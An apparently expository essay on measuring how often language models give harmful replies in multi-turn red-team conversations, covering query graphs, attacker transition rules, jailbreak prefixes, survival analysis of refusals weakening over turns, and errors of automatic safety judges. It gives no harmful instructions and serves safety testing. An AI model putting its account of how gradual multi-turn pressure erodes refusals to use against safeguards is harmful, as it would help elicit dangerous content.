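Taken literally, the formula lets a tester send each of the 100 queries once in a new conversation, note the refusals, and compute every transition probability in advance. The pair (*v*, *S*) is then a sufficient state. But the simulated user reacts to replies that the model might not give in the actual conversation. The bakery model refuses T on its own but answers it after D, so the program would record a refusal, and try to move away from the target, just after the model had revealed the recipe. T has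 no other neighbour in this graph, so no path would change, but in a larger graph many could. Wang and colleagues found that surrounding questions make refusals less likely, which is the situation in which the two versions differ.

If the program checks the reply from the conversation itself, the simulated user responds to the model. The state then has to include the transcript as well as the pair (*v*, *S*), because the same queries in another order can lead to a different reply. The confidence interval remains valid, since it only requires that the tester draw every conversation independently and under the same rule.

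The program in *Lumos* searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Its example has only two turns, and only the first reply affects the choice of query. No turns come before that reply, so the example fits both versions. According to *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, the C3LLM framework is open source. Anyone who reuses it should check which reply goes to the refusal detector and say so in the specification.

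### Where the probabilities should come from

Equal probabilities are a reasonable default when a tester knows nothing about what users do next. They are easy to reproduce and leave little room for tuning the rule until a model looks safe or dangerous. They still make some conversations more likely than others, as the 14 bakery paths show, and they are not based on how people behave.

A tester with conversation logs can estimate the probabilities from counts. Suppose ten users in the logs asked D, and eight of them went on to T, two to C and none to B. With the raw shares, no simulated user would ever go from D to B, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each count. Adding 1 gives 9/13 for T, 3/13 for C and 1/13 for B.

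A set of 100 queries has 9,900 ordered pairs, so even a large conversation log will have no examples of most transitions. Counting moves between groups of utterances, as Burdisso and colleagues do, needs much less data. The logs also record users' reactions to whichever model they were talking to. If the model under test refuses more often, its users might ask different follow-up questions.

The third possibility is to imitate an attacker, as the target-endpoint and refusal-responsive rules do. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* presents C3LLM's rules as rising levels of adversarial capability, from independent queries to paths to adaptive sampling. This order is a sensible way to rank what each simulated user knows, but harm rates may not rise in the same order. In the bakery example, the adaptive rule gives a lower harm rate than the free-endpoint rule. Even the adaptive user can only choose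 from a prepared list, whereas real attackers write new messages.

In C3LLM's main experiments, the program puts a jailbreak text in front of each query with a probability of 0.2, but only under the random-node rule. About two-thirds of five-turn conversations under that rule contain at least one such text. Comparing the published figures for this rule with those for the path rules therefore can't isolate the effect of the links between queries.

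The right source of probabilities depends on the decision. A company that wants to know what its ordinary users will encounter needs logs, while one worried about deliberate misuse needs an attacker's rule. Equal probabilities are enough for tracking one model through successive versions, provided they stay the same.

### Estimating one rule from another rule's conversations

Conversations with a model cost money, so a tester may want to use one set of them to estimate the harm rate under several rules. Importance sampling makes this possible. Suppose that the tester drew the conversations under rule *P* and wants the harm rate under rule *Q*. Each conversation gets a weight equal to its probability under *Q* divided by its probability under *P*:

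> *w*ᵢ = *Q*(path *i*) / *P*(path *i*)
>
> estimated harm rate under *Q* = (sum of *w*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ) / (sum of *w*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if conversation *i* contains a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Conversations that *Q* would produce more often than *P* get more weight. The model's reply probabilities cancel out because its reply depends on the messages it has received, not on how the tester chose them. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes *Z*, which would be hard to calculate for a rule that reacts to the model. For such a rule, the tester needs a record of the refusals, since the probability of each step depends on them.

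Converting the bakery results from the free-endpoint rule to the target-endpoint rule gives every path that ends in D or T a weight of 2.6 and every other path a weight of 0. Multiplying the free-endpoint harm rate of 3/13 by 2.6 gives 60%, the correct rate under the target-endpoint rule. But only about 19 of 50 conversations end in D or T, so the estimate is no more precise than one from 19 new conversations under that rule.

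The reverse calculation is impossible because the target-endpoint rule never produces a conversation that ends in A, B or C, and no weight can correct for conversations that were never sampled. Every conversation that is possible under *Q* must also be possible under *P*.

Even when that condition holds, the weights can be so uneven that they are useless. The effective sample size measures this:

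> effective sample size = (sum of *w*ᵢ)² / (sum of *w*ᵢ²)

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of conversations. If 49 conversations have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is about 1.5, and the estimate depends mostly on whether that one conversation was harmful. Long conversations can make the weights more uneven because the ratios multiply. A sequence that is twice as likely under *Q* at each transition has a weight of 16 after four transitions and 512 after nine.

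Random-node conversations are therefore a poor basis for estimating a path rule. If 30% of the pairs in a graph are linked, five random queries form a path only about 0.8% of the time, and most sets of 50 conversations would contain no path.

The method works much better when the rules are very similar. For example, changing the weighting in the refusal-responsive rule from 2.5 to 1.5 changes a weight by at most a factor of 1.67 per transition, ignoring *Z*. Wang and colleagues could have estimated neighbouring ratios from the same conversations, which would have removed much of the chance variation between settings.

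A tester can also limit the weights in advance by drawing half the conversations from rule *Q* and half from a rule designed to find harmful replies. If the tester calculates *P* as the mixture of the two, *P* is always at least half of *Q*, so no weight can exceed 2. This can help with rare failures, but the standard interval for counting harmful conversations doesn't apply to weighted results, so the tester needs a different one.

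### Searching for failures

All of these methods require the tester to know how likely each conversation was, which is much harder when a program learns from earlier failures. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to look for gaps in the factual knowledge of ten language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several smaller ones. Each link in its knowledge graph is a fact, and the program counts the model's wrong and right answers about it. These counts define a range of plausible error rates for that fact. In each round, the program draws an error rate at random from every fact's range, turns the facts with the highest draws into questions, and updates the counts. It also adds a model's results on one fact to the counts for neighbouring facts, assuming that a model that gets one fact wrong will probably get related facts wrong too.

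In a simulation on a graph of basketball facts, the program estimated the error rates of the hardest facts as accurately as four and a half passes through the whole graph would, using 65% of the computation.

However, a search that targets likely errors can overstate how often a model fails overall. Suppose that a model gets 100 of 1,000 facts wrong, and a search examines 200 facts, including 80 of those 100. The model fails on 40% of the examined facts but only 10% of all facts. Zheng and colleagues report a "win rate", the share of examined facts that a model got right more often than wrong. They ran 60 rounds of 64 facts on each graph, so their program examined at most 3,840 of the 8,704 facts it could ask about in the film graph, and it favoured those where it expected errors. The win rate therefore probably understates what a model knows about the whole graph.

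A tester could correct for this by recording each fact's chance of selection in every round and reweighting the results. When the program picks the highest of thousands of random draws, that chance has no simple formula, but a computer can estimate it by repeating the draws many times without questioning the model. For conversations, it is easier to estimate the harm rate and search for failures separately. *Lumos* requires every run to start from the same state with no memory of earlier runs, which rules out learning from failures but keeps the sample valid. After estimating the harm rate from such a sample, a tester can run a directed search on the same graph and give the developers the failures it finds to fix, without including them in the estimate.

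## Choosing the length of the conversation

C3LLM's main experiments use conversations of five turns. The harm rate depends on the number of turns as well as on the graph and the transition rule, and a tester can raise the measured harm rate of almost any model by running longer conversations.

### When extra turns can only raise the rate

Extending finished conversations by one turn can raise the share that count as harmful or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The earlier replies stay the same, so a conversation that contained a harmful one still counts as harmful, and the new reply could make a harmless conversation harmful.

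Under the random-node rule, the first three queries of a five-query sequence have the same distribution as a three-query sequence, so a longer test continues a shorter one.

C3LLM's path rules draw the last query first, so a longer path has an extra query at the beginning. The model then answers all the later queries in a different context, which could make it more cautious. For example, a second bakery model might give away the recipe when the user asks D and then T, but refuse if the user has already asked C. If every conversation ends in T, a two-turn conversation can only be D, T, so the harm rate is 100%. At three turns, half the conversations are B, D, T and half are C, D, T, so the rate falls to 50%.

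Discarding dead ends can also lower the rate, even when the program draws forwards. In the original bakery model, if every conversation opens with D, one in three moves on to T at the second turn and gets the recipe. At three turns, the program discards exactly those conversations, because T has no neighbour except D, so the harm rate is zero. Dead ends become more common as paths get longer. On the bakery graph, the free-endpoint rule discards no draws at two turns, 13% at three, 37% at four and 80% at five.

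The success rate of attacks can fall as dialogues get longer. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small image-and-text model, on a benchmark that groups dialogues by length. Attacks succeeded in 25.6% of two-turn dialogues, 41.9% at four turns, 38.4% at six and 33.5% at eight. The rate could not have fallen if the longer dialogues had been the shorter ones with turns added at the end, and any harmful reply had counted as a success.

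### How fast the rate rises

The simplest assumption is that every turn carries the same risk *h* of a harmful reply, whatever happened before it. A conversation then stays harmless for *n* turns with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so

> harm rate after *n* turns = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A risk of 1% per turn gives a harm rate of 4.9% after five turns and 50% after 69. (The same multiplication weakens worst-case safety guarantees as conversations get longer.)

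The bakery model doesn't follow this formula. Under the random-node rule, the user gets the recipe when D appears in the conversation and T appears later. The probability that D and T fill any given pair of positions in that order is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and a conversation of *n* turns has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of positions. The harm rate is therefore *n*(*n* − 1)/40.

| Turns | Bakery model | Constant risk, matched at two turns |
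| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 30% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 12% |

A tester who measured two turns and extrapolated with the constant-risk formula would expect 12% at five turns, less than a quarter of the true rate. Each new query can combine with all the queries before it, so the risk grows faster than the number of turns.

The rate can also level off sooner than the formula predicts. Suppose half of a graph's paths carry a 20% risk of harm at every turn and the other half carry none. The average risk on the first turn is 10%. By the fifth turn, more than half of the risky paths have produced harm, so the average risk among the remaining paths is 5.8%, although none of them has become safer.

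In *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, Wang and colleagues tested conversations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 turns with five models, using one randomly chosen scenario and the target-endpoint path rule. The bounds generally rose with length for Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-Sonnet-4, but barely changed for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral-Large. The researchers think the bounds rose because longer conversations give an attacker more opportunities. They consider gpt-oss more robust to length, and Mistral so unsafe in short conversations that extra turns make little difference.

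Longer conversations may produce more harm only partly because they give it more opportunities to occur. Under the target-endpoint rule, every conversation, even one with a single turn, ends with a query fairly close to the harmful target, and longer conversations add queries before it. These earlier queries add chances for harm and also change the context of the last query, which can make a refusal less likely. A tester could separate the two effects by recording how often the last reply is harmful at each length. If that share stays the same while the harm rate rises, the additional harm comes from the earlier turns.

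The flat result for gpt-oss would make sense if the model fails mainly on the last query and the earlier ones hardly affect its answer. It is hard to reconcile with a constant risk per turn unless that risk is very small, because even 5% per turn would add up to 37% over nine turns. For Mistral, the explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a harm rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points, and chance could hide much of that increase in samples of 50.

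### Risk turn by turn

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics for studying how long it takes until something happens, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Here the event is the first harmful reply. Let *K* be the turn on which it comes. The hazard is the risk at turn *t* among conversations that have been harmless so far, and the survival curve gives the probability of getting past turn *t* without harm:

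> hazard: *h*(*t*) = Pr [ *K* = *t*, given that *K* ≥ *t* ]
>
> survival: *S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))
>
> harm rate after *n* turns = 1 − *S*(*n*)

If the hazard is the same at every turn, this reduces to the constant-risk formula. For the bakery model under the random-node rule, the hazard is zero on the first turn, then 5%, 10.5%, 17.6% and 28.6% on the next four.

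The hazard can also fall steeply. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. Of 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe on the second turn, a hazard of 54%. Of the 1,350 that remained safe, 224 turned unsafe on the third turn, a hazard of 17%.

Many studies instead report the share of all replies at a given turn that are unsafe, including replies in conversations that had already failed. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* for three open-weight models and two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 15% to 44% of 51st replies. The harm rate can't be lower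 than the share of unsafe replies at any single turn. Since 56% to 85% of 51st replies were unsafe, at least that share of conversations contained an unsafe reply.

The simulated user's messages became milder later in these conversations, yet the replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message. They caution that a message can look harmless by itself and still pursue the original aim.

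The shape of the curve also depends on how the follow-up questions are chosen. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) put medical questions to GPT-4.1-mini over four turns. With fixed follow-up questions, the share of unsafe replies went from 34.5% on the first turn to 50.9%, 60.3% and 58.6% on the next three. With an adversary that wrote its messages live, the share jumped from 34.8% to 77.7% on the second turn and then hardly changed. A conversation long enough for one transition rule may therefore be too short for another.

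*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the most detailed study of the hazard in longer conversations, but it concerns wrong answers instead of harmful ones. The researchers asked nine models questions from 39 academic subjects. They kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, then pushed back up to eight times, for instance by citing an expert or claiming that everyone disagreed. A conversation failed at the first wrong answer, and the data covered 36,951 turns. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would be about round 3.9. The risk therefore seems to have grown as the pressure continued, as the researchers also concluded. The experiment didn't test whether refusals of dangerous requests weaken in the same way.

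Hu and colleagues applied survival analysis to safety directly. Their dialogues have between one and ten turns, which creates a difficulty: a dialogue that ends harmlessly after four turns provides no information about the fifth. The Kaplan–Meier estimator deals with this by dividing the failures at each turn by the number of dialogues that reached that turn without failing:

> estimated *S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*m*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*m*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*m*ₜ)

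Here *m*ᵢ is the number of dialogues that reached turn *i* without a failure, and *d*ᵢ is the number that failed on that turn. Suppose that 10 of 100 dialogues fail on the first turn, 30 end there without a failure, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail on the second. In total, 22% of the dialogues fail, but the estimated harm rate after two turns is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

The team compared a model before and after safety training on multi-turn conversations. In their main analysis, a reply fails if it scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0, so a model that always gave one would fail immediately. Their results with a threshold of 0, where only negative scores count as failures, are much closer to a measure of harm. The estimated probability of getting through ten turns without a negative score was 9% before the training and 80% after it.

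If every conversation runs to the full length, as in C3LLM, a tester can count how many have turned harmful by each turn. The estimator becomes useful if the tester keeps paths that stop early at a dead end. It assumes that those conversations would have been as risky as the others had they continued, which is doubtful if the dead ends are all in one part of the graph.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tools to study AI agents that help with illegal tasks, but it counts fresh attempts instead of turns.

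### When the outcome determines the length

Automated attacks usually stop as soon as they succeed, which can make long conversations look much safer than they are. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) ran 7,525 attacks on four models, with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and the rest ran for all eight turns.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the path that the messages traced through an encoder's vector space. Given one attack of each kind, it ranked the successful one higher 99% of the time. But much of this performance came from the number of turns, which many of the path measurements reflect. When they kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six, the figure dropped to between 65% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

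A simple table of success rates by length would be just as misleading, because anyone who read it as showing the effect of length would conclude that long conversations protect the model. Every attack that ended before the sixth turn succeeded, because only success could end an attack early. Of the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six turns, 21.9% succeeded.

Survival analysis gives a sensible answer from the same data. About 61% of all attacks succeeded within the first five turns, and 21.9% of the rest succeeded in the last three. The average hazard was therefore about 17% per turn over the first five turns and 8% over the last three. Some of this decline probably occurred because attacks on easier targets succeeded early and left the harder ones, since success rates for the four models ranged from 48% to 81%.

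Li and colleagues found that conversations tended to last longer when the user's messages had moved further in total, and they suggest that models adapt to gradual change. This finding has a related problem, because total movement adds up over the turns and longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. Even when conversations are compared at the same turn, those that have survived several abrupt changes may simply be the ones in which the model was more robust from the start.

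Stopping a conversation after the first harmful reply saves money and does not distort the harm rate. The tester only has to record the turn in which that reply occurred and treat the conversation's length as an outcome of the test.

### The shortest conversation that reaches harm

A tester can look for the least a user has to write to get a harmful reply, instead of fixing the conversation's length and estimating the rate of harmful replies. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* defines conversational length as the total length of the user's messages. The minimum conversational length for a harmful output is the total length of the shortest set of messages that produces it.

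Length alone can be misleading, since a short message may be hard to think of. The paper therefore also uses conversational complexity, defined as the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's messages, which is roughly the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce them. No program can calculate this exactly for every text, so the researchers approximate it with the language model Llama 2. They add up −log *p* for each message, where *p* is the probability that Llama 2 assigns to the message given the conversation so far, which gives predictable messages low scores.

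The paper illustrates the difference with three conversations that lead to the same dangerous output. The first uses a long fictional pretext and has a length of 2,224 bits and a complexity score of 352. The second uses a short string of odd characters, with a length of 128 bits and a score of 134. The third uses two plain messages, with a length of 504 bits and a score of 115. The plain conversation is almost four times as long as the odd string, but it has the lowest complexity and is the one an ordinary person is most likely to type.

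Finding the minimum would mean trying every shorter conversation, so in practice any harmful conversation gives only an upper limit on it. A query graph makes a smaller search possible. If 30% of the pairs in a graph of 100 queries are linked, there are 2,970 two-query paths, counting both directions, and a tester could run them all. In the bakery example, this search would find the path D, T.

The researchers also measured the length and complexity of about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from early Anthropic models. The most harmful fifth were somewhat longer and more complex than the least harmful fifth, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so in this collection complexity adds little information beyond length. People decided when to give up, so the lengths may partly reflect how the attempts were going.

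### Setting a maximum and comparing models

The tester should choose the maximum length before the test, ideally from data on how long real conversations last. A small pilot can help if the tester excludes its conversations from the final estimate. Someone who tries five lengths and reports only the most striking result will tend to exaggerate the risk.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) objects to counting a harmful reply at any turn, because an attacker with no turn limit could keep asking until one attempt succeeded by chance. It argues that even with a limit of *N* turns, the count is comparable to the success rate of *N* separate attempts. It scores only the last turn, which is reasonable for comparing attackers that plan for a final request, but a safety test that did the same would miss real failures. In *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one, and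 by then the user had already read the unsafe advice. Counting a harmful reply at any turn up to a maximum fixed in advance rules out unlimited attempts and still includes these cases.

Reporting the harm rate after every turn, not just the last, lets readers choose the length that matters to them. Under the random-node rule, one set of nine-turn conversations gives the rate at every length up to nine, because the first five turns, for example, are a valid five-turn conversation. The path rules need a new set for each length, because the first five queries of a nine-query path don't have the right ending, and the model answered the last five with four earlier queries already in the conversation.

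Comparisons between models also need to use the same number of turns, because the models' safety ranking can change with the length of the conversation. A model with a constant risk of 10% per turn has a harm rate of 34% after four turns and 41% after five. Under the random-node rule, the bakery model's rates are 30% and 50%, so it looks safer than the constant-risk model in a four-turn test but more dangerous in a five-turn test.

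A fair comparison between conversation lengths also requires equal testing budgets. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack methods under common limits on turns, retries and total exchanges, and found that these limits substantially changed the ranking. Long conversations take more computation partly because the model has to process the whole history at every turn. It reprocesses earlier exchanges 10 times in total over five turns and 45 times over ten. With 50 conversations per setting, a nine-turn test also collects 450 replies, while a one-turn test collects 50. To find out whether conversation itself makes a model less safe, a tester should compare each nine-turn conversation with the same nine queries sent separately.

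## Running the conversations, judging the replies and computing the interval

Once the tester has fixed the graph, the transition rule and the length, a program can run the conversations. The resulting confidence interval accounts for random variation in the sample but not for systematic mistakes by the judge, which can matter more.

### One run of a three-turn test

*Lumos* writes C3LLM's test as a short program. The first line sets the number of runs, the confidence level and the statistical method, and the remaining lines describe a single run. On the bakery graph, a run might go like this:

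1. The program draws B from the whole graph, then D from the neighbours of B, then T from the unused neighbours of D.
2. It sends B to the model and stores the reply.
3. It sends B, the first reply and D as one prompt, and stores the second reply.
4. It sends all of that again with the second reply and T added. The third reply contains the recipe.
5. The judge rates each reply as safe (1) or unsafe (0).
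6. The run returns "true" if all three replies are safe. Here it returns "false".

The program therefore estimates the probability that a conversation stays safe. The harm rate is 1 minus this probability, so the upper bound for safety gives the lower bound for harm, and vice versa. A range of 51% to 79% for safety means 21% to 49% for harm.

Only the final "true" or "false" enters the calculation, but the tester should keep the transcripts so that a second judge can be tried without running the conversations again. *Lumos* reports that waiting for the model under test took 99% of the running time.

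### Keeping the runs independent

The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that the result of one run doesn't affect the probabilities in another and every run has the same harm rate. Turns within a run can influence each other because the whole conversation counts as one observation, so fifty conversations of five turns each give a sample size of 50, not 250.

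*Lumos* requires that every outside tool in the test, including the judge, keep no memory between runs and not change its behaviour during the test. A tool's output may be random, as long as the same input always leads to the same probabilities.

Caching breaks the first condition. In the extreme case, a faulty program replays one stored conversation 50 times. If the harm rate is 30%, the tester has a 70% chance of recording 50 harmless conversations and reporting that the rate is at most 7.1%.

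An ordinary cache, which returns the stored reply when a prompt repeats, does less damage. If the program draws the first query at random from 100, about 10 of 50 conversations will start with a query already used, and the cache will return the same first reply. Later prompts rarely match because they include the conversation so far. A semantic cache is worse because it can return the answer to a different question. Some providers also store intermediate calculations for a repeated opening, which is harmless because the model still writes a new reply.

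The judge also needs a new session for every run. If an alarming reply from one conversation stayed in its context, the judge might rate replies in the next conversation more leniently.

A silent model update breaks the second condition. Suppose a provider replaces a model halfway through a test, and the old version has a harm rate of 40% and the new one 10%. The estimate will be around 25%, which is wrong for both versions. *Lumos* states that the judges in earlier work met both conditions, but outsiders can hardly confirm this when the judge runs on a company's servers, as GPT-4o did for C3LLM. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic safety judges, left proprietary models out of its tests partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice.

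Testers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of each model, where the provider offers one, and by recording the time of every conversation. They can also run the models and targets in random order instead of finishing one before starting the next. An update will then affect all the targets for that model about equally, and testers can look for a sudden change in the results over time.

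### From a count to an interval

C3LLM uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If *n* independent conversations each turn harmful with probability *p*, then

> Pr [ exactly *i* harmful conversations ] = C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* conversations out of *n*. After observing *k* harmful conversations, the tester solves two equations:

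> Upper end: the *p* for which Pr [ *k* or fewer harmful ] = 2.5%
>
> Lower end: the *p* for which Pr [ *k* or more harmful ] = 2.5%

The upper end of the interval is the highest harm rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as few harmful conversations as were observed, and the lower end is the lowest rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. If none of 50 sampled conversations is harmful, the lower end is zero and the upper end is the harm rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which is 7.1%.

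| Harmful conversations out of 50 | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 17 | 34% | 21.2% to 48.8% |
| 30 | 60% | 45.2% to 73.6% |

If many testers ran the same specification independently, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate (as the judge measures it). The method's main advantage is that this holds for any harm rate and any sample size, but its intervals are often somewhat wider than necessary.

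### How many conversations are enough

Fifty conversations are enough to distinguish a model that fails in most conversations from one that rarely fails, but not to show that failures are very rare. A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful replies in 50 conversations.

With no failures, an upper bound below 1% requires 368 conversations, because that is the first *n* for which 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.025. A bound below 0.1% requires 3,688. With one failure, the 1% bound requires 555. Kaur's figure of 299 for a 1% bound with no failures is smaller because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side.

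At five turns each, 368 conversations produce 1,840 replies. Running that many for each of C3LLM's 68 main targets produces about 125,000 replies per model and transition rule, compared with 17,000 at 50 conversations per target. The tester should choose the number of conversations in advance, because someone who keeps adding them until the interval looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

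Wang and colleagues tried sample sizes from 10 to 100 on one specification with Llama-3.3-70B. They report that the interval narrows at first and stabilises at around 50 conversations, and they chose 50 to balance cost and precision. The choice is reasonable, but the interval keeps narrowing beyond 50, and halving its width takes about four times as many conversations. If 60% of conversations are harmful, the interval is 62 percentage points wide with 10 conversations, 28 with 50 and 20 with 100.

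They also concluded that the procedure is reliable because their ten repeat runs varied little. At a harm rate of 60%, the number of harmful conversations out of 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the highest and lowest of ten runs will typically differ by about 10 conversations, or 20 percentage points, by chance alone. Much larger differences would suggest that the runs weren't independent. But repeating the runs can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

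### What a small judging error does to a conversation

A judge can mistakenly flag a harmless reply (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a miss). The chance of wrongly counting a harmless conversation as harmful grows with each reply, because one false alarm is enough.

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge flags 2% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a conversation with five replies is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. In 50 such conversations, the judge would flag about five on average. The interval for five is 3.3% to 21.8%, which excludes the model's true rate of zero.

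False alarms may cluster in practice. For example, if the judge misunderstands the subject of a conversation, it may wrongly flag several of the replies. The same number of false alarms then affects fewer conversations.

The same arithmetic makes longer conversations look more dangerous. The perfectly safe model's measured harm rate rises from 2% at one turn to 16.6% at nine. Part of any increase in measured harm with length may therefore come from the judge's errors.

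If the judge misses 20% of harmful replies, it will usually miss about a fifth of the conversations that contain only one. If a conversation contains two and the judge's errors are independent, it misses both only 4% of the time. The error rate for conversations therefore depends on how many harmful replies they contain, so a tester should measure it on whole conversations.

### Correcting for known error rates

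Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. The measured harm rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

> measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

> true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

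*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the share of flagged answers for the judge's sensitivity and specificity when a language model judges another model's answers. If both are 90% and the judge flags 17 of 50 conversations (34%), the corrected estimate is (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 30%.

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above. Judging errors therefore shrink the differences between safe and dangerous models, so a true difference of 50 points would appear as 40.

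The correction also widens the interval. A tester normally estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, and the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. With 100 labelled conversations of each kind, the interval in the example above is 14% to 48%, compared with 21% to 49% before the correction. More test conversations narrow the interval only up to a point. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a tester with unlimited test data still needs about 200 labelled cases to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

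The corrected rate can be negative. If the judge in the example flags none of 50 conversations, the formula gives −12.5%, and the tester reports zero. But a judge with a specificity of 90% would pass all of 50 harmless conversations only about once in 200 tests, so the specificity on these conversations is probably higher than the estimate from the labelled sample.

For a model with a low harm rate, it may be simpler for people to read every flagged conversation. If the judge wrongly flags 9.6% of a safe model's 368 conversations, people have about 35 to read. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch harmful replies the judge missed, so people should also read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

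### How well model judges agree with people

Wang and colleagues follow earlier studies in using GPT-4o as their judge. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human raters on 300 replies in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 150 replies unsafe, and the raters labelled 136. GPT-4o therefore raised false alarms on at least 14 of the 164 replies that the raters considered safe, or 8.5%, and on one more for each unsafe reply it missed. At a rate of 8.5%, 36% of harmless five-turn conversations would count as harmful.

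GPT-4o must have had a lower false-alarm rate on some of C3LLM's conversations, because for several specifications it flagged none of the 50 conversations. Each set of 50 contains 250 replies, and the absence of false alarms puts its false-alarm rate for those replies below about 1.5%. Many of them were probably refusals, which are easy to judge.

Other studies found fairly good agreement. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator had a kappa of 0.86 on whether 185 replies gave usable harmful content. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.74 for reasoning models' final answers in a validation sample of 80 items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checked replies against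 a list of undesirable behaviours, the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%).

These averages can hide large differences between the models that wrote the replies. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with people on multi-turn conversations. A GPT judge agreed with people on 91% of the conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, but on only 13% of those with a small DeepSeek model. It gave no false alarms on the DeepSeek conversations, so all the disagreement came from harm it missed. A tester relying on this judge would have thought the DeepSeek model far safer than people did.

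The other judge, Llama Guard, agreed with people on 77% of the same DeepSeek conversations, but its kappa was only 0.145, and it flagged 60% of the conversations that people considered harmless. When most conversations are harmful, a judge can have high raw agreement with people by flagging nearly everything.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. People labelled 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced under attacks, and rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing. A flag on a difficult reply is therefore weak evidence, though judges may still be useful in a full test, which would include the plain refusals that the first judge passed and this sample left out. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because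 on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3's replies to HarmBench requests, the measured share of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation came from rewording alone. The range was much smaller in C3LLM's two main categories, at 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. But 4.3 points is still large relative to the average harmful share for chemical and biological requests, which was 5.5%. The requests were also direct and single-turn, and an answer in the middle of a conversation may be harder to classify. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which wording is best.

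*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

The definition of harm also differs between studies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers count a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if the instructions it gives would not work. C3LLM's judge checks whether the answer reveals the target. A judge that performs well under one definition may perform badly under the other.

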